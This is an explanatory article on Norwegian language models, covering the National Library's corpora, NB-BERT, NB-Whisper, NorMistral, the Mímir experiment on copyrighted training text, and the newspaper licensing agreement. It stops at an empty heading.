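# Norwegian large language models: the National Library, NorwAI and the Mímir project

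## The National Library's collection and the first Norwegian models

Norwegian large language models are programs that analyse or write Norwegian text. A handful of institutions build them, nearly all public or academic. Norwegian has about five million speakers and two official written forms. Bokmål, which is close to the speech of Oslo and was influenced by Danish, dominates daily life. Nynorsk resembles some rural dialects, especially on the west coast, and about 13% of school pupils wrote it in 2023. The Sámi languages are also official in Norway but belong to a different family, Uralic. The largest, Northern Sámi, has between 15,000 and 25,000 speakers across Norway, Sweden and Finland.

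A language model estimates which words fit a given context. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, numbers that training adjusts step by step to improve the estimates. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. A tokeniser built mainly for English splits Norwegian into small pieces, and every extra token adds computing time. In *Small Languages, Big Models*, Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) counted 1.79 tokens per word of Bokmål and 2.63 per word of Northern Sámi for Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

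In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers who train from scratch begin with random weights, so they choose all the text the model learns from, but they need a great deal of it. In a warm start, also called continued pretraining, they begin with the weights of an existing "starting model", which is usually foreign and already handles English well. Either way, the resulting model can only continue a text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good answers.

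Norwegian developers are short of text at every stage. Samuel and colleagues put the filtered public supply at about 24 billion words, roughly a thousandth of what exists for English, and much less is available in the smaller languages. When the National Library of Norway crawled the websites of state institutions around the start of 2025, it collected 1.7 billion tokens of Bokmål, 165 million of Nynorsk and 2.2 million of Northern Sámi. It collected fewer than 400,000 tokens each of Southern and Lule Sámi.

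Three groups build most Norwegian large language models: the National Library of Norway, the research centre NorwAI, and the Language Technology Group at the University of Oslo. The National Library describes itself in its research policy as part of the country's research infrastructure (National Library of Norway, 2023). It runs an AI lab and the Language Bank, which supplies text and speech collections to researchers. NorwAI is based at NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes how the centre makes the NorLLM family of models with news text from partners such as the media group Schibsted and the public broadcaster NRK.

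NorwAI trains on Idun, NTNU's own computing cluster. The Oslo group depends on Sigma2, the national provider of high-performance computing, which also gives Norwegian researchers time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Erik Velldal, a professor in the group, reports in *Large Language Models at University of Oslo* (2024) that training a model with 100 million parameters took two months on a Norwegian cluster in 2020 and six hours on LUMI. Parliament's funding for 2025 was modest, with NOK 20 million for the Library's work on models and another NOK 20 million for computing through Sigma2, according to Brygfjeld's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* (2025).

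### Legal deposit and what the Library may do with it

The National Library is important in this field because of its collection. It receives what publishers in Norway put out under legal deposit rules, and it has been scanning the collection since 2006. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that the Library has scanned nearly every Norwegian-language book and about 85% of all newspapers published in Norway.

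Others hold the copyright to the recent works in the Library's collection, though. A regulation under the Copyright Act lets the Library use works, including legally deposited ones, as the basis for language corpora "for research purposes". In 2015 Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, added a clause to the Legal Deposit Act that opens the archive of Norwegian web pages to research and documentation.

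The scope of "research" is disputed. In 2024 Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of rights holders' associations, objected to a description of the Language Bank's resources as openly available to both the public and private sectors. In its view, that went beyond both the regulation and the EU directive's exception for research bodies. The National Library of Norway, by contrast, argued in its own consultation response that the existing research provisions should also cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

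In practice the Library can compile and study books and newspapers that are still in copyright and controlled by publishers, but it cannot pass them on. Training models for general use is harder still. Brygfjeld, the Library's special adviser on AI, wrote in March 2025 that in most cases nobody could train on recent literature and newspapers without infringing someone's rights. Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), an agreement with the Library on training, addresses this problem.

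### NB-BERT

The Library's first influential model dates from 2021. In *Operationalizing a National Digital Library*, Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues (2021) examined whether scanned pages were good enough to train on. The publicly available Norwegian text at the time came to about 5 gigabytes, or 818 million words, mostly from Wikipedia and online newspapers. With the Library's holdings, they reached 109 gigabytes, or 18.4 billion words, some printed as early as 1814.

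Scanning produces errors, especially with old type or poor paper. The software that converts page images to text gives each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. The team used these scores to filter the text automatically, removing paragraphs that averaged below 0.8 and pages below 0.9. It removed everything scanned from 2006 to 2008, because the software used in those years gave scores that were too high. It also removed duplicate paragraphs and documents with very few words, such as cartoons and picture books. The team estimated that 83% of the remaining text was Bokmål and 12% Nynorsk.

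NB-BERT has the same design as BERT, a Google model. Developers train such models by hiding some of the words in a passage and having the model predict them. To fill the gap in "the ferry leaves the ___ at noon", the model has to use the words on both sides, and over billions of such exercises it learns numerical representations of words in context. The team started training from the weights of multilingual BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, including only about 1.1 gigabytes of Norwegian.

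Such a model can fill in a missing word, but it does not write prose or hold a conversation. Developers make it useful by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on labelled examples of one task, such as marking the names in a text or sorting reviews into positive and negative. Outside researchers did this soon after the release. *NorDial* (2021) reports that a fine-tuned NB-BERT gave the best results in sorting tweets into Bokmål, Nynorsk and written dialect.

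In 2021 the team compared three models, including NorBERT, which the Oslo group had trained from scratch on about 5 gigabytes of text. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | Multilingual BERT | NorBERT | NB-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names, Bokmål | 83.8 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
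| Finding names, Nynorsk | 85.6 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Parts of speech, Bokmål | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Positive or negative review | 69.7 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| Party of a speaker in parliament | 78.4 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Finding names, Finnish | 88.7 | 81.5 | 85.8 |

The comparison, if anything, favours multilingual BERT, because the team chose the fine-tuning settings that worked best for it and reused them for the other models. Training on the new text somewhat reduced performance in languages it did not include, such as Finnish and Spanish.

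The table does not show why NB-BERT beat NorBERT. NB-BERT was trained on about twenty times as much text, but it also had the warm start. Kummervold and colleagues concluded that "size matters" and speculated that quantity matters more than clean text, but acknowledged that they had not tested the effect of scanning errors.

Models based on NB-BERT are still in use in 2026. The Library's nb-sbert-v2-large, built on the larger version of NB-BERT, turns a sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can then match a query to a description that shares no words with it. In *A Norwegian embedding model for the collection*, published by Nasjonalmuseet (the National Museum), Tord Nilsen describes trying the model on the museum's pictures. Multilingual models from Google, OpenAI and Voyage had returned red paintings for the query "redsel"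 (dread), while the Library's model returned Munch's *The Scream*. It returned no dogs for "man's best friend", although the equivalent Norwegian phrase worked. These were a few searches rather than a measurement, and the museum had not settled on a model, but the results fit the pattern in the 2021 table of better performance in Norwegian and weaker performance elsewhere.

### The Norwegian Colossal Corpus

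The Library published NB-BERT but, mainly for legal reasons, could not publish the text it was trained on, so others still faced a shortage of Norwegian text. The Library therefore assembled a second collection from material it could give away, the Norwegian Colossal Corpus, which Kummervold, Wetjen and de la Rosa (2022) presented in *The Norwegian Colossal Corpus*. It held 49 gigabytes, a little over 7 billion words. The *Encyclopædia Britannica* has about 40 million words, according to a 2024 report from Mediebedriftene, the media companies' association.

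| Material | Words (millions) | Why the Library could share it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from public bodies | 3,498 | Outside copyright under section 14 of the Copyright Act |
| Newspapers, scanned and online | 2,561 | Agreements with publishers, non-commercial use only |
| Books | 861 | Mostly out of copyright |
| Wikipedia | 141 | Open licence |

Half the corpus is text from ministries, agencies and parliament. Section 14 covers reports, laws and statements from central and local authorities, and usually work that they commission. On that basis, the Library harvested about 9.2 million PDF files from 311 public institutions. It left out court verdicts to protect privacy. The books can be shared freely because they are old. Kummervold and colleagues noted their older language style and called for research into its effect on models.

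The newspapers were the main source of modern, edited prose, but the other party could end the agreement that covered them. In December 2024, NbAiLab, the Library's AI lab, stopped distributing newspapers under that agreement at the request of media houses. The corpus has shrunk to 30 gigabytes, though it still includes some newspapers on more open terms. If the public documents have kept their 2022 size, they now make up about four fifths of the corpus. The Norwegian in it is now more bureaucratic than what the developers of the early models had.

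### NB-Whisper

Speech was a harder problem because Norwegian has no spoken standard. People use their dialects everywhere, including on the news and in parliament. The Nordic Dialect Corpus records 38 pronunciations of the word for "who", which is spelled "hvem" in Bokmål and "kven" in Nynorsk. A transcription program has to map all of them to one spelling, which depends on the written form the user wants, not the speaker's dialect. In *Whispering in Norwegian*, Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024) set out to adapt OpenAI's speech model, Whisper, for this task.

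They kept Whisper's design and continued training from OpenAI's weights. The first round used about 22,000 hours of audio with text, mostly NRK programmes with subtitles, plus audiobooks, parliamentary debates and an older set of recordings made for speech technology. Subtitles are poor training data for exact transcription because subtitlers condense what people say. A perfect word-for-word transcript would differ from NRK's subtitles in around 30% of the words.

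The team therefore ran the partly trained models over the whole collection and used their output to find bad clips, such as those whose text contained phrases missing from every model's output or lacked phrases that every model produced. It deleted clips that failed a test rather than correcting them. About 6,000 hours remained, and the team trained the models on these in a shorter second round intended to stop them from inventing words. The team acknowledges that the method also discards good material. This presumably includes many clips in unusual dialects, because the filter relies on models that transcribe those dialects least accurately.

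The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. Suppose the correct transcript is "Jeg vet ikke hvem som kommer på møtet i morgen" (I don't know who is coming to the meeting tomorrow), and the program writes "Jeg veit ikke hvem kommer på møte i morgen". It has replaced "vet" with "veit", dropped "som" and replaced "møtet" with "møte". These three errors in ten words give a rate of 30%. But "veit" is also correct Bokmål, and *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022) uses "vet" and "veit" to show that the measure penalises variants that readers would accept.

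The results, in per cent, were as follows. Fleurs and NST are test sets of Bokmål, Common Voice of Nynorsk.

| Model size | Fleurs: OpenAI | Fleurs: NB-Whisper | NST: OpenAI | NST: NB-Whisper | Common Voice: OpenAI | Common Voice: NB-Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 76.4 | 15.2 | 73.7 | 8.1 | over 100 | 28.0 |
| Small | 29.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | 3.1 | over 100 | 19.9 |
| Medium | 15.5 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 60.2 | 17.0 |
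| Large | 10.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 30.0 | 12.6 |

Fleurs is the fairest of the three test sets for Bokmål, because NB-Whisper had trained on other recordings from the NST set, though with different speakers. On Fleurs, the large NB-Whisper model still made over a third fewer errors than OpenAI's large model, and the small one also made fewer errors than OpenAI's large model. The small model's accuracy matters to anyone who wants to transcribe confidential meetings on their own machine. Nynorsk transcription improved from barely usable to roughly one error in eight words.

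All three tests use scripted speech, and people drift towards the written language when they read aloud. The results are therefore a weak guide to performance on free conversation in dialect, the problem that prompted the project. The team had no Norwegian test sets for invented words or long recordings, so it judged these only by inspection. It also found the design poorly suited to live transcription.

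Users still seem to have been satisfied. *Fra ord til økosystem* (2025) found little practical use of Norwegian-made language models, except for the Library's Whisper model. Agenda Kaupang and Simula Research Laboratory conducted the survey for the digitalisation ministry, using documents and interviews.

### NorMistral

The University of Oslo has followed a stricter rule, using only public text and releasing models that anyone may use without restriction. It released its first NorBERT in early 2021, which *Large-Scale Contextualised Language Modelling for Norwegian* (Kutuzov, Barnes and colleagues, 2021) describes. Improved versions followed two years later, and *NorBench* (2023) presents them together with NorT5, a model that can also produce text. In 2022, the Library made the first large text-writing model for Norwegian, NB-GPT-J-6B, by training an English model further.

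In 2023 the Oslo group trained three models of 7 billion parameters on LUMI, two from scratch and one starting from Mistral AI's English model. *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT* (Aakre, 2024) reports that the training text contained over 30 billion words and that the models went through it six times.

Two of these models allow a direct test of the warm start, since they share the same design, tokeniser and Norwegian text. Samuel and colleagues found that the warm-started model scored 64.8 on questions about a given passage, against 43.7 for the one trained from scratch, and 57.9 against 48.2 on quiz questions from NRK. Only their Norwegian training was equal, however. The warm-started model also drew on the English training that Mistral AI had already paid for, which is why the approach appeals to a small country.

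The next model, NorMistral-11B, pushed the same idea further. By the usual rule of thumb for matching model size to training text, 24 billion words justify about one billion parameters. The group got to 11.4 billion by starting from Mistral-Nemo, by adding Scandinavian languages, English and program code, and by repeating the scarce text, up to 16 times for the smallest languages. The training then ran in three steps:

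1. The group built a new tokeniser for the languages of Norway. It needs 1.22 tokens per Bokmål word where Mistral-Nemo's needs 1.79, which makes the model over 30% faster on Norwegian.
2. For 1,000 training steps it adjusted only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token, and froze the rest. Without this the mismatch between new tokens and old weights would have wrecked much of what the model already knew.
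3. It then trained all the parameters on 250 billion tokens, which took 8.5 days on 256 graphics processors.

The group released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. The model did better than Mistral-Nemo on most Norwegian tests but worse on two adapted from international ones. Samuel and colleagues suspect that Mistral-Nemo's training data may have included the answers to such tests, but they cannot check because Mistral AI has not disclosed its training text. The Oslo group's rule of using only public text therefore covers the Norwegian part of NorMistral-11B's training, but the group cannot confirm that the rest meets it.

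## Does copyrighted text make a Norwegian model better? The Mímir experiment

The Oslo group loses little by using only public text if other text would not have improved its models. Rights holders are convinced that it would have. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the association of non-fiction writers and translators treat it as settled that language models improve when developers train them on Norwegian newspapers and books. They argue that newspapers supply current language and public debate, while books supply long connected texts, complex reasoning and specialist knowledge. On this view, protected text, meaning books and newspapers still in copyright and controlled by publishers, has a value that developers cannot find elsewhere.

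The rival view is that a model needs a large amount of decent text, whoever owns it. Kummervold and colleagues leaned toward this view after training NB-BERT. The best evidence for it comes from English. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text and two models of 7 billion parameters trained on it. These did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power but on unlicensed text. But Norwegian has far less than 8 terabytes of open text. A Norwegian developer who excludes copyrighted text loses quantity as well as quality, and an experiment would have to separate the two effects.

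In 2024, Norway ran a large experiment, the Mímir project, to test whether copyrighted text improves Norwegian language models. The text clearly improved models trained from scratch but barely helped warm-started ones. The experiment's design made it impossible to tell whether the benefit came from the quality of the text or from having more of it.

### The commission

In Forfatterforeningen's *Leiarbrev august 2023*, the leader of the Norwegian Authors' Union told members that the union had no reports of anyone training machines on Norwegian fiction. But Danish authors suspected that their books had been used this way, and the leader thought it naive to assume that Norwegian books had not been. In November, rights holders demanded compensation from the government for the use of their material in training.

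The Ministry of Culture and Equality responded on 8 December by asking the National Library to organise a joint study of the value of protected text in training Norwegian models, and then to consider, based on the results, whether there was a basis for paying rights holders. The text of the commission appears in NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024). On 5 January 2024 the Library, NorwAI and the Oslo group agreed that the Library would build one text collection with protected text and one without, and that the other two would choose the models and the tests. They kept the compensation scheme out of the project.

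The final report was due on 1 July, which left the team six months to collect the text, train the models and create many of the tests, since few existed for Norwegian. *The Mímir Project* (National Library of Norway, 2024) acknowledges that the shortage of time influenced every decision.

### Two collections and 17 models

The base corpus contained 40.1 billion words from Wikipedia, web crawls, program code, government reports, and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. The extended corpus added copyrighted books and newspapers from the Library's legal deposit collection, bringing the total to 82.1 billion words. Where scans were poor or articles were behind a paywall, the team obtained the text from media companies, including NRK, TV 2, Amedia and Schibsted.

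The experiment measured the effect of adding a great deal of publisher-controlled text to a base corpus that already had a little, so it did not cleanly compare copyrighted text with free text. The base corpus included some recent newspapers, which the Library had obtained under earlier agreements on language technology, and much of what crawlers collect from the web is also in copyright. The Norwegian edition of the report, Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), describes this corpus only as "mainly" free of copyrighted content.

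All 17 models had 7 billion parameters and the same design as Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI:

- The team trained four main models, one from scratch and one from Mistral 7B's weights on each corpus.
- It trained nine more by continuing from the from-scratch base model for 10,000 steps, each time on a different subset of the protected text.
- It made the last four by instruction-tuning the main models on nearly 5,000 examples.

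Each main model trained for 64,000 steps of about 4 million tokens, or 256 billion tokens in all. The models on the extended corpus therefore trained on the same amount of text as the others, but with more variety and less repetition. De la Rosa and colleagues estimate that training went through the base corpus about three times and the extended corpus twice, and they cite earlier research suggesting that a model still benefits from text repeated that often. They also trained a separate tokeniser on each corpus, found that the two split words almost identically, and used the base one throughout.

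The subsets divided the protected text into newspapers and books, fiction and non-fiction, and original and translated works. Many books had no genre label, so the team built a classifier that distinguished fiction from non-fiction with 98% accuracy.

The team compared the models on 28 tasks from NorEval, a set of Norwegian tests led by the University of Oslo, and grouped the tasks into nine skills. The tasks include judging whether a review is positive, answering quiz questions from NRK and translating between Bokmål, Nynorsk and English. The team gave each model every task in several wordings and with up to 16 worked examples, and kept the best score. It then averaged the scores within each skill and added up the nine averages. The total therefore reflects how well each model does with the prompts that worked best for it. It also gives some measures unusual weight. "Variation and readability",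 calculated from things like repeated words and sentence length, counts as much as world knowledge.

### Newspapers helped and fiction did not

The team reported the following average changes from the base model trained from scratch. The changes are relative, so a gain of 6.73% would raise a score of 50 to about 53.4.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the extended corpus | 42.0 | +6.73% |
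| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone gave nearly the whole benefit with about a fifth of the added words. Non-fiction books gave half as much, and fiction was the only subset that made the model worse.

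The fiction model also produced the most varied text and did worst on grammar and punctuation. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023 and is known for writing page after page without a full stop. A model trained on such prose presumably learns to break the rules in the same way, which a punctuation test counts as errors.

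These figures fit neither view well. Fiction is professionally edited and protected by copyright, yet it lowered the score, so copyright alone doesn't indicate that a text is valuable to a model. But if any decent text worked equally well, fiction should have done about as well as newspapers. Most likely, text helps when it resembles the tests, and NorEval consists largely of facts, summaries and correct standard prose.

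### The gap nearly closes with a warm start

The team also ranked the four main models on each skill, with 1 as the best.

| Skill | Base, from scratch | Extended, from scratch | Base, warm start | Extended, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| World knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
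| Commonsense reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Norwegian language | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Summarisation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variation and readability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Among the models trained from scratch, the extended model ranks above the base model on all nine skills. Among the warm-started models, it ranks higher on four, lower on three and level on two. The warm-started extended model leads in Norwegian language, where the base model comes third. In its commentary, the team credits the base model with that lead, but the ranks do not support this. The warm-started base model comes first on world knowledge, where newspapers might seem most useful.

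The warm-started base model also outranks the extended model trained from scratch on six of the nine skills. On these tests, starting from a French company's free weights usually helped more than adding the Library's whole copyrighted collection. This result is relevant in practice because the Oslo group used a warm start to make NorMistral-11B.

The small gap has two likely explanations. Mistral 7B may already have learned from its mostly English text much of what it would otherwise have learned from protected Norwegian text, such as general knowledge and how to follow an argument. Or Mistral AI may have trained it on protected text, in which case the "base" model had some of it too. The team could not check whether it had, just as the Oslo group could not with Mistral-Nemo.

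Some foreign developers have used Norwegian books. Digi.no's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* (2026) reports that researchers at BI Norwegian Business School and OsloMet found works by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset used to train Meta's Llama and other models. The works included 21 of the 47 volumes in Margit Sandemo's fantasy series *Sagaen om Isfolket*. But the finding does not concern Mistral AI, and nearly all the books were fiction, the only kind of text that did not help in Mímir. That makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible, though both could be true.

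Instruction tuning raised the scores of all four main models and narrowed the gap between them, but the team still concluded that a model's main strengths come from pretraining. The smaller gap is the one that matters to someone who uses only the finished assistant.

### Weaknesses in the design

The most serious problem is that the extended corpus differs from the base corpus in more than protected text. It has 42.0 billion more words, but the protected books and newspapers account for only 26.1 billion of them. The remaining 16 billion, well over a third of the addition, are presumably mostly in foreign languages, because the team added foreign text to keep the proportions between languages the same.

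The team also had no model trained on an equal amount of additional Norwegian text from other sources. Without one, the experiment cannot show whether the 6.73% gain came from the quality of the protected text or from having more varied text to learn from. The result supports the practical claim that Norwegian models trained from scratch do better with the protected collection than without it, but not the claim that only protected text could have produced the gain. Rights holders can fairly point out that there may be little other Norwegian text to try, but that argument rests on the scarcity of Norwegian text rather than the quality of the protected collection.

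The nine subset models trained for 10,000 steps longer than the base model they were compared with, about 16% more training. None of the 17 models was a control that spent those extra steps on the base text, so some of the 6.37% gain for newspapers may come from longer training. The ranking of the subsets is more reliable, since all nine models had the same number of extra steps. If longer training helps in general, fiction did more harm than its figure suggests.

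But fiction had its own disadvantage because its subset was small. To give every subset the same number of training steps, the team repeated small ones, such as fiction and translated books, more than five times, and newspapers only about twice. Repetition exaggerates a text's effect, and the team did not know whether the pattern would hold without it. The team proposed removing one kind of text at a time from the extended corpus and training from scratch on the rest, but comparing the two methods would have taken about five times the computing power.

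Timing may also matter, because the subset models were trained on the additional fiction only after 64,000 steps of other training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied 18 English training runs and estimated how far each sampled text moved a model towards its final parameters. By this measure, literature was more useful early in training, and scientific and technical text was more useful later. The models were English, and text that moves a model towards its final parameters does not necessarily improve its skills. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that the −1.40% figure for fiction would apply to a model trained on it from the beginning.

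Chance is the main uncertainty in comparing the two warm-started models. The team called the difference between them very small and did not test whether it was statistically significant. It also trained each model only once, so it is unknown how much scores would vary between runs on the same text. The two models also ran on different hardware, one on Nvidia processors and the other on AMD's. To check whether this mattered, the team had trained identical smaller models at each institution, and their final losses (a measure of prediction error) differed by less than 0.05. That result is more reassuring for the large gap between the models trained from scratch than for this small one. The warm-started results are compatible with a slight benefit, a slight loss or no effect.

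The tests barely covered creative writing, which often requires human judges. The team acknowledged that this may have tilted the tests towards routine, commercially useful tasks. Fiction's low score is therefore little guide to whether novels would help a model write a story or hold a convincing tone. Fiction scored highest on varied text, the closest the tests came to measuring those abilities. Payments based on the table would reflect how much novels help with grammar exercises and quizzes.

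### The "core" models

The team never intended to release the models trained on the protected collection. The base models were trained on data that included newspapers the Library had obtained under its language-technology agreements. The Library understood these agreements to concern the structure of the language, the words and how they fit together, more than the intellectual content. Some rights holders disputed the agreements, so the project withheld the base models as well.

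In their place it released "core" models, trained without the disputed newspapers, which amounted to about a billion words. These performed on par with the base models. This is compatible with the large gain from newspapers, because the omitted text was only about 2.5% of the base corpus, and the newspaper subset was nine times as large as the omitted text. The result shows that a developer can leave out a small amount of newspaper text without hurting performance.

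Early in 2025 NorwAI used the core text as the Library's contribution to its own training corpus. Gulla and colleagues put that corpus at 88.45 billion tokens after the addition of transcripts from NRK, more Sámi text and other material.

### Evidence since 2025

No direct replication of Mímir appears to exist. Outsiders would have difficulty replicating it because the protected text and the models trained on it are not public. Two later studies are relevant to its result, and their findings differ somewhat.

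*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without text from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling. Leaving this text out caused almost no loss of general knowledge. There were signs that high-quality copyrighted sources may help models in specialised fields, especially late in training. The general knowledge result fits the view that text is largely interchangeable for general purposes, although the researchers had far more other web text to draw on than Norway has.

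The study closest to the Norwegian case is the Swedish *Reading the News*. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training two recent Mistral AI models on 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works, and tested them on six tasks, including headlines, summaries and general-knowledge quizzes. Training the smaller model on the articles alone lowered its average score from 39.7 to 37.0, probably because it lost earlier skills. The average rose to 41.5 when program code, English and general Swedish text made up 30% of the training data.

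The larger model, which used this mixture, improved most on facts. Its score on questions about Sweden rose from 20.6 to 40.8, but its average on an existing general benchmark for Swedish fell from 58.7 to 45.9. A training method that limits changes to the weights gave a similar gain in facts and reduced the average only to 57.4.

So a warm-started model can learn a great deal from newspapers without a general benchmark detecting it. Mímir's tests may have failed to detect a similar benefit, but they included NRK's quiz questions, and the extended model still did not lead in world knowledge. Borggren and colleagues had no model trained on the same amount of other Swedish text, so their results also leave open whether the benefit was specific to newspapers.

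Norwegian institutions have mostly repeated Mímir's headline result without its limits. Sigma2, the computing provider, reported "significant performance improvements" in *Mímir* (2025). The Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) wrote in *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* (2025) that models trained on protected text achieve better quality, but did not mention fiction or warm starts. The Library and Kopinor state in their contract of December 2025, published in English as Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), that the project established the "substantial value" of such text. This reading is defensible for newspapers and for models trained from scratch.

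The case for books is weaker. Kopinor and its co-signatories argued in October 2026 that books and newspapers complement each other, so the state should pay for both. In Mímir, adding non-fiction books to newspapers raised the gain only from 6.37% to 6.52%, and adding all books written in Norwegian lowered it to 5.51%. These results do not establish the signatories' claim, but it may well be right. The number of training steps was fixed, so every book replaced some newspaper text, and the figures therefore do not prove that books add nothing. The tests also hardly measured the qualities that the signatories claim for books, such as long reasoning and literary range.

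## Who is paid for the text, and on what terms

Norwegian writers asked for payment before Mímir had produced any results. In 2023 Forfatterforbundet, an authors' union, said that training on protected works without an agreement was illegal, and asked the government to set aside NOK 100 million in the 2024 budget so that developers could negotiate agreements with authors. NBU (2023), the association of children's writers, made the same demand. Both cited the library lending payment, which the state gives authors because the public can borrow their books for free.

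So far the state has paid only for newspapers. Under an agreement of 19 December 2025, the National Library pays NOK 45 million a year for the right to train models on newspaper text and give the models away. Kopinor and the Library have negotiated an agreement on books, but it has no funding. The newspaper agreement gives rights holders some income and a say over future training, but little control over models the Library has already released.

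### What each side wants

Mediebedriftenes Landsforening (MBL), the media companies' association, negotiated the newspaper agreement, and Kopinor signed it. Publishers want good Norwegian models that do not compete with them. In interviews for *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026), MBL manager Geir Engen argued that the training text determines whether a model understands Norwegian conditions, and Pernille Børset, who heads MBL's legal department, said that nobody should be able to use the models to make something that competes with the media.

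Dag Idar Tryggestad, leader of the Norwegian Union of Journalists (Norsk Journalistlag), told Greger that the recognition of journalism's value mattered more than the money. In its *Representantforslag om et styrket vern av opphavsrett i møte med kunstig intelligens* (2026), the union also asks for detailed, checkable information about the works and datasets used to train each model. It argues that without this information, nobody can enforce a right to payment or to opt out.

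Book authors also wanted protection from their own publishers. In 2024 three authors' unions and the publishers' association agreed to add terms on AI to the standard contracts for fiction. Forleggerforeningen's *Addendum til normalkontraktene for skjønnlitteratur om generativ kunstig intelligens* (2024) bars a publisher from training AI on a book or letting anyone else do so. The parties intended this as a safeguard until a collective scheme for AI training exists, according to Den norske Forfatterforening's *Tilleggsprotokoll fra 2024 om regulering av KI* (2024). The authors were therefore objecting to unpaid training without consent, not to training as such. NFFO (2023), which represents non-fiction writers and translators, even argued that a good Norwegian model would help the country keep control of its language.

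The government wants the models to be free and rights holders to be paid. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, the government argued at the launch of the first newspaper-trained models in August 2026 that the state compensates the newspapers, and that public bodies and companies can then use the models freely.

The case for unrestricted models comes more from practice than from public statements. The Oslo group releases NorMistral-11B under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Brygfjeld pointed out that Norway is so digitised that training text is, in principle, abundant. Supporters of unrestricted models could add that taxpayers already fund the Library's collection, the computing and the fee, and that every restriction makes the models less useful to them.

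### The newspaper agreement

The main terms in Kopinor's contract with the Library are as follows.

| Subject | Terms | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Text included | Newspapers published in Norway, after a delay of one year | 2 |
| Text left out | Pictures, sound, magazines, weeklies and the specialist press | 2 |
| Models left out | Specialised models that can deliver media and news services | 2 |
| Access to the training text | The Library may not share it with third parties unless the rights holders agree | 9 |
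| Withdrawal | Rights holders may exclude their works from future training | 16 |
| Payment | NOK 45 million for 2026, then adjusted for consumer prices | 17 |
| Ordinary exit | 1 January 2028 at the earliest, with notice by the end of September 2027 | 24 |

The wording of the one-year delay is unclear. The English contract covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which could be read as covering only articles less than a year old. The Norwegian wording in the Kopinor contract, "opp til ett år fra publiseringstidspunktet", is no clearer. But the parties agree on the intention. Kopinor's website describes the material as more than one year old, and Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) describes it as "one year old or older".

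The National Library of Norway counts the one-year delay back from a model's publication, so the cutoff moves forward with each new model. Børset gave a stricter limit in November 2026, saying the Library could so far train only on text up to the end of 2024. Borealis 2, released in August 2026, stops at that date, although the Library's reading would have allowed some text from 2025. The delay matters to publishers because, as Børset noted, the newest content is the most valuable.

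If withdrawals leave the remaining text unrepresentative in volume, language, genre or period, clause 19 allows the Library to end the agreement at once or ask to renegotiate the fee. A single local paper can leave without much effect, but if several large groups left, the payment to everyone else could fall.

The licence is not exclusive, so publishers can still sell the same text to other developers. The Library can help deliver the text to companies that get the publishers' permission.

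### The extended collective licence

Kopinor can normally sign only for the rights holders it represents, but newspaper archives also contain work by others, such as freelancers who never joined a union. The Library could not realistically find and ask them all. Section 63 of the Copyright Act provides for an extended collective licence, which applies the agreement to these outsiders' published work if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this kind of use. Kopinor and the Library already use such a licence for Bokhylla ("the Bookshelf"), which gives people in Norway online access to books published up to 2005.

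Training a language model is a new use for this rule, and clause 20 divides the risk. If the extended licence turns out not to cover training, the Library and Kopinor split the cost of outsiders' claims equally. If it does cover training, Kopinor pays any claims over use that follows the agreement. The state's NOK 45 million therefore buys a good deal of insurance against claims, but not complete legal certainty.

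### The NB-License

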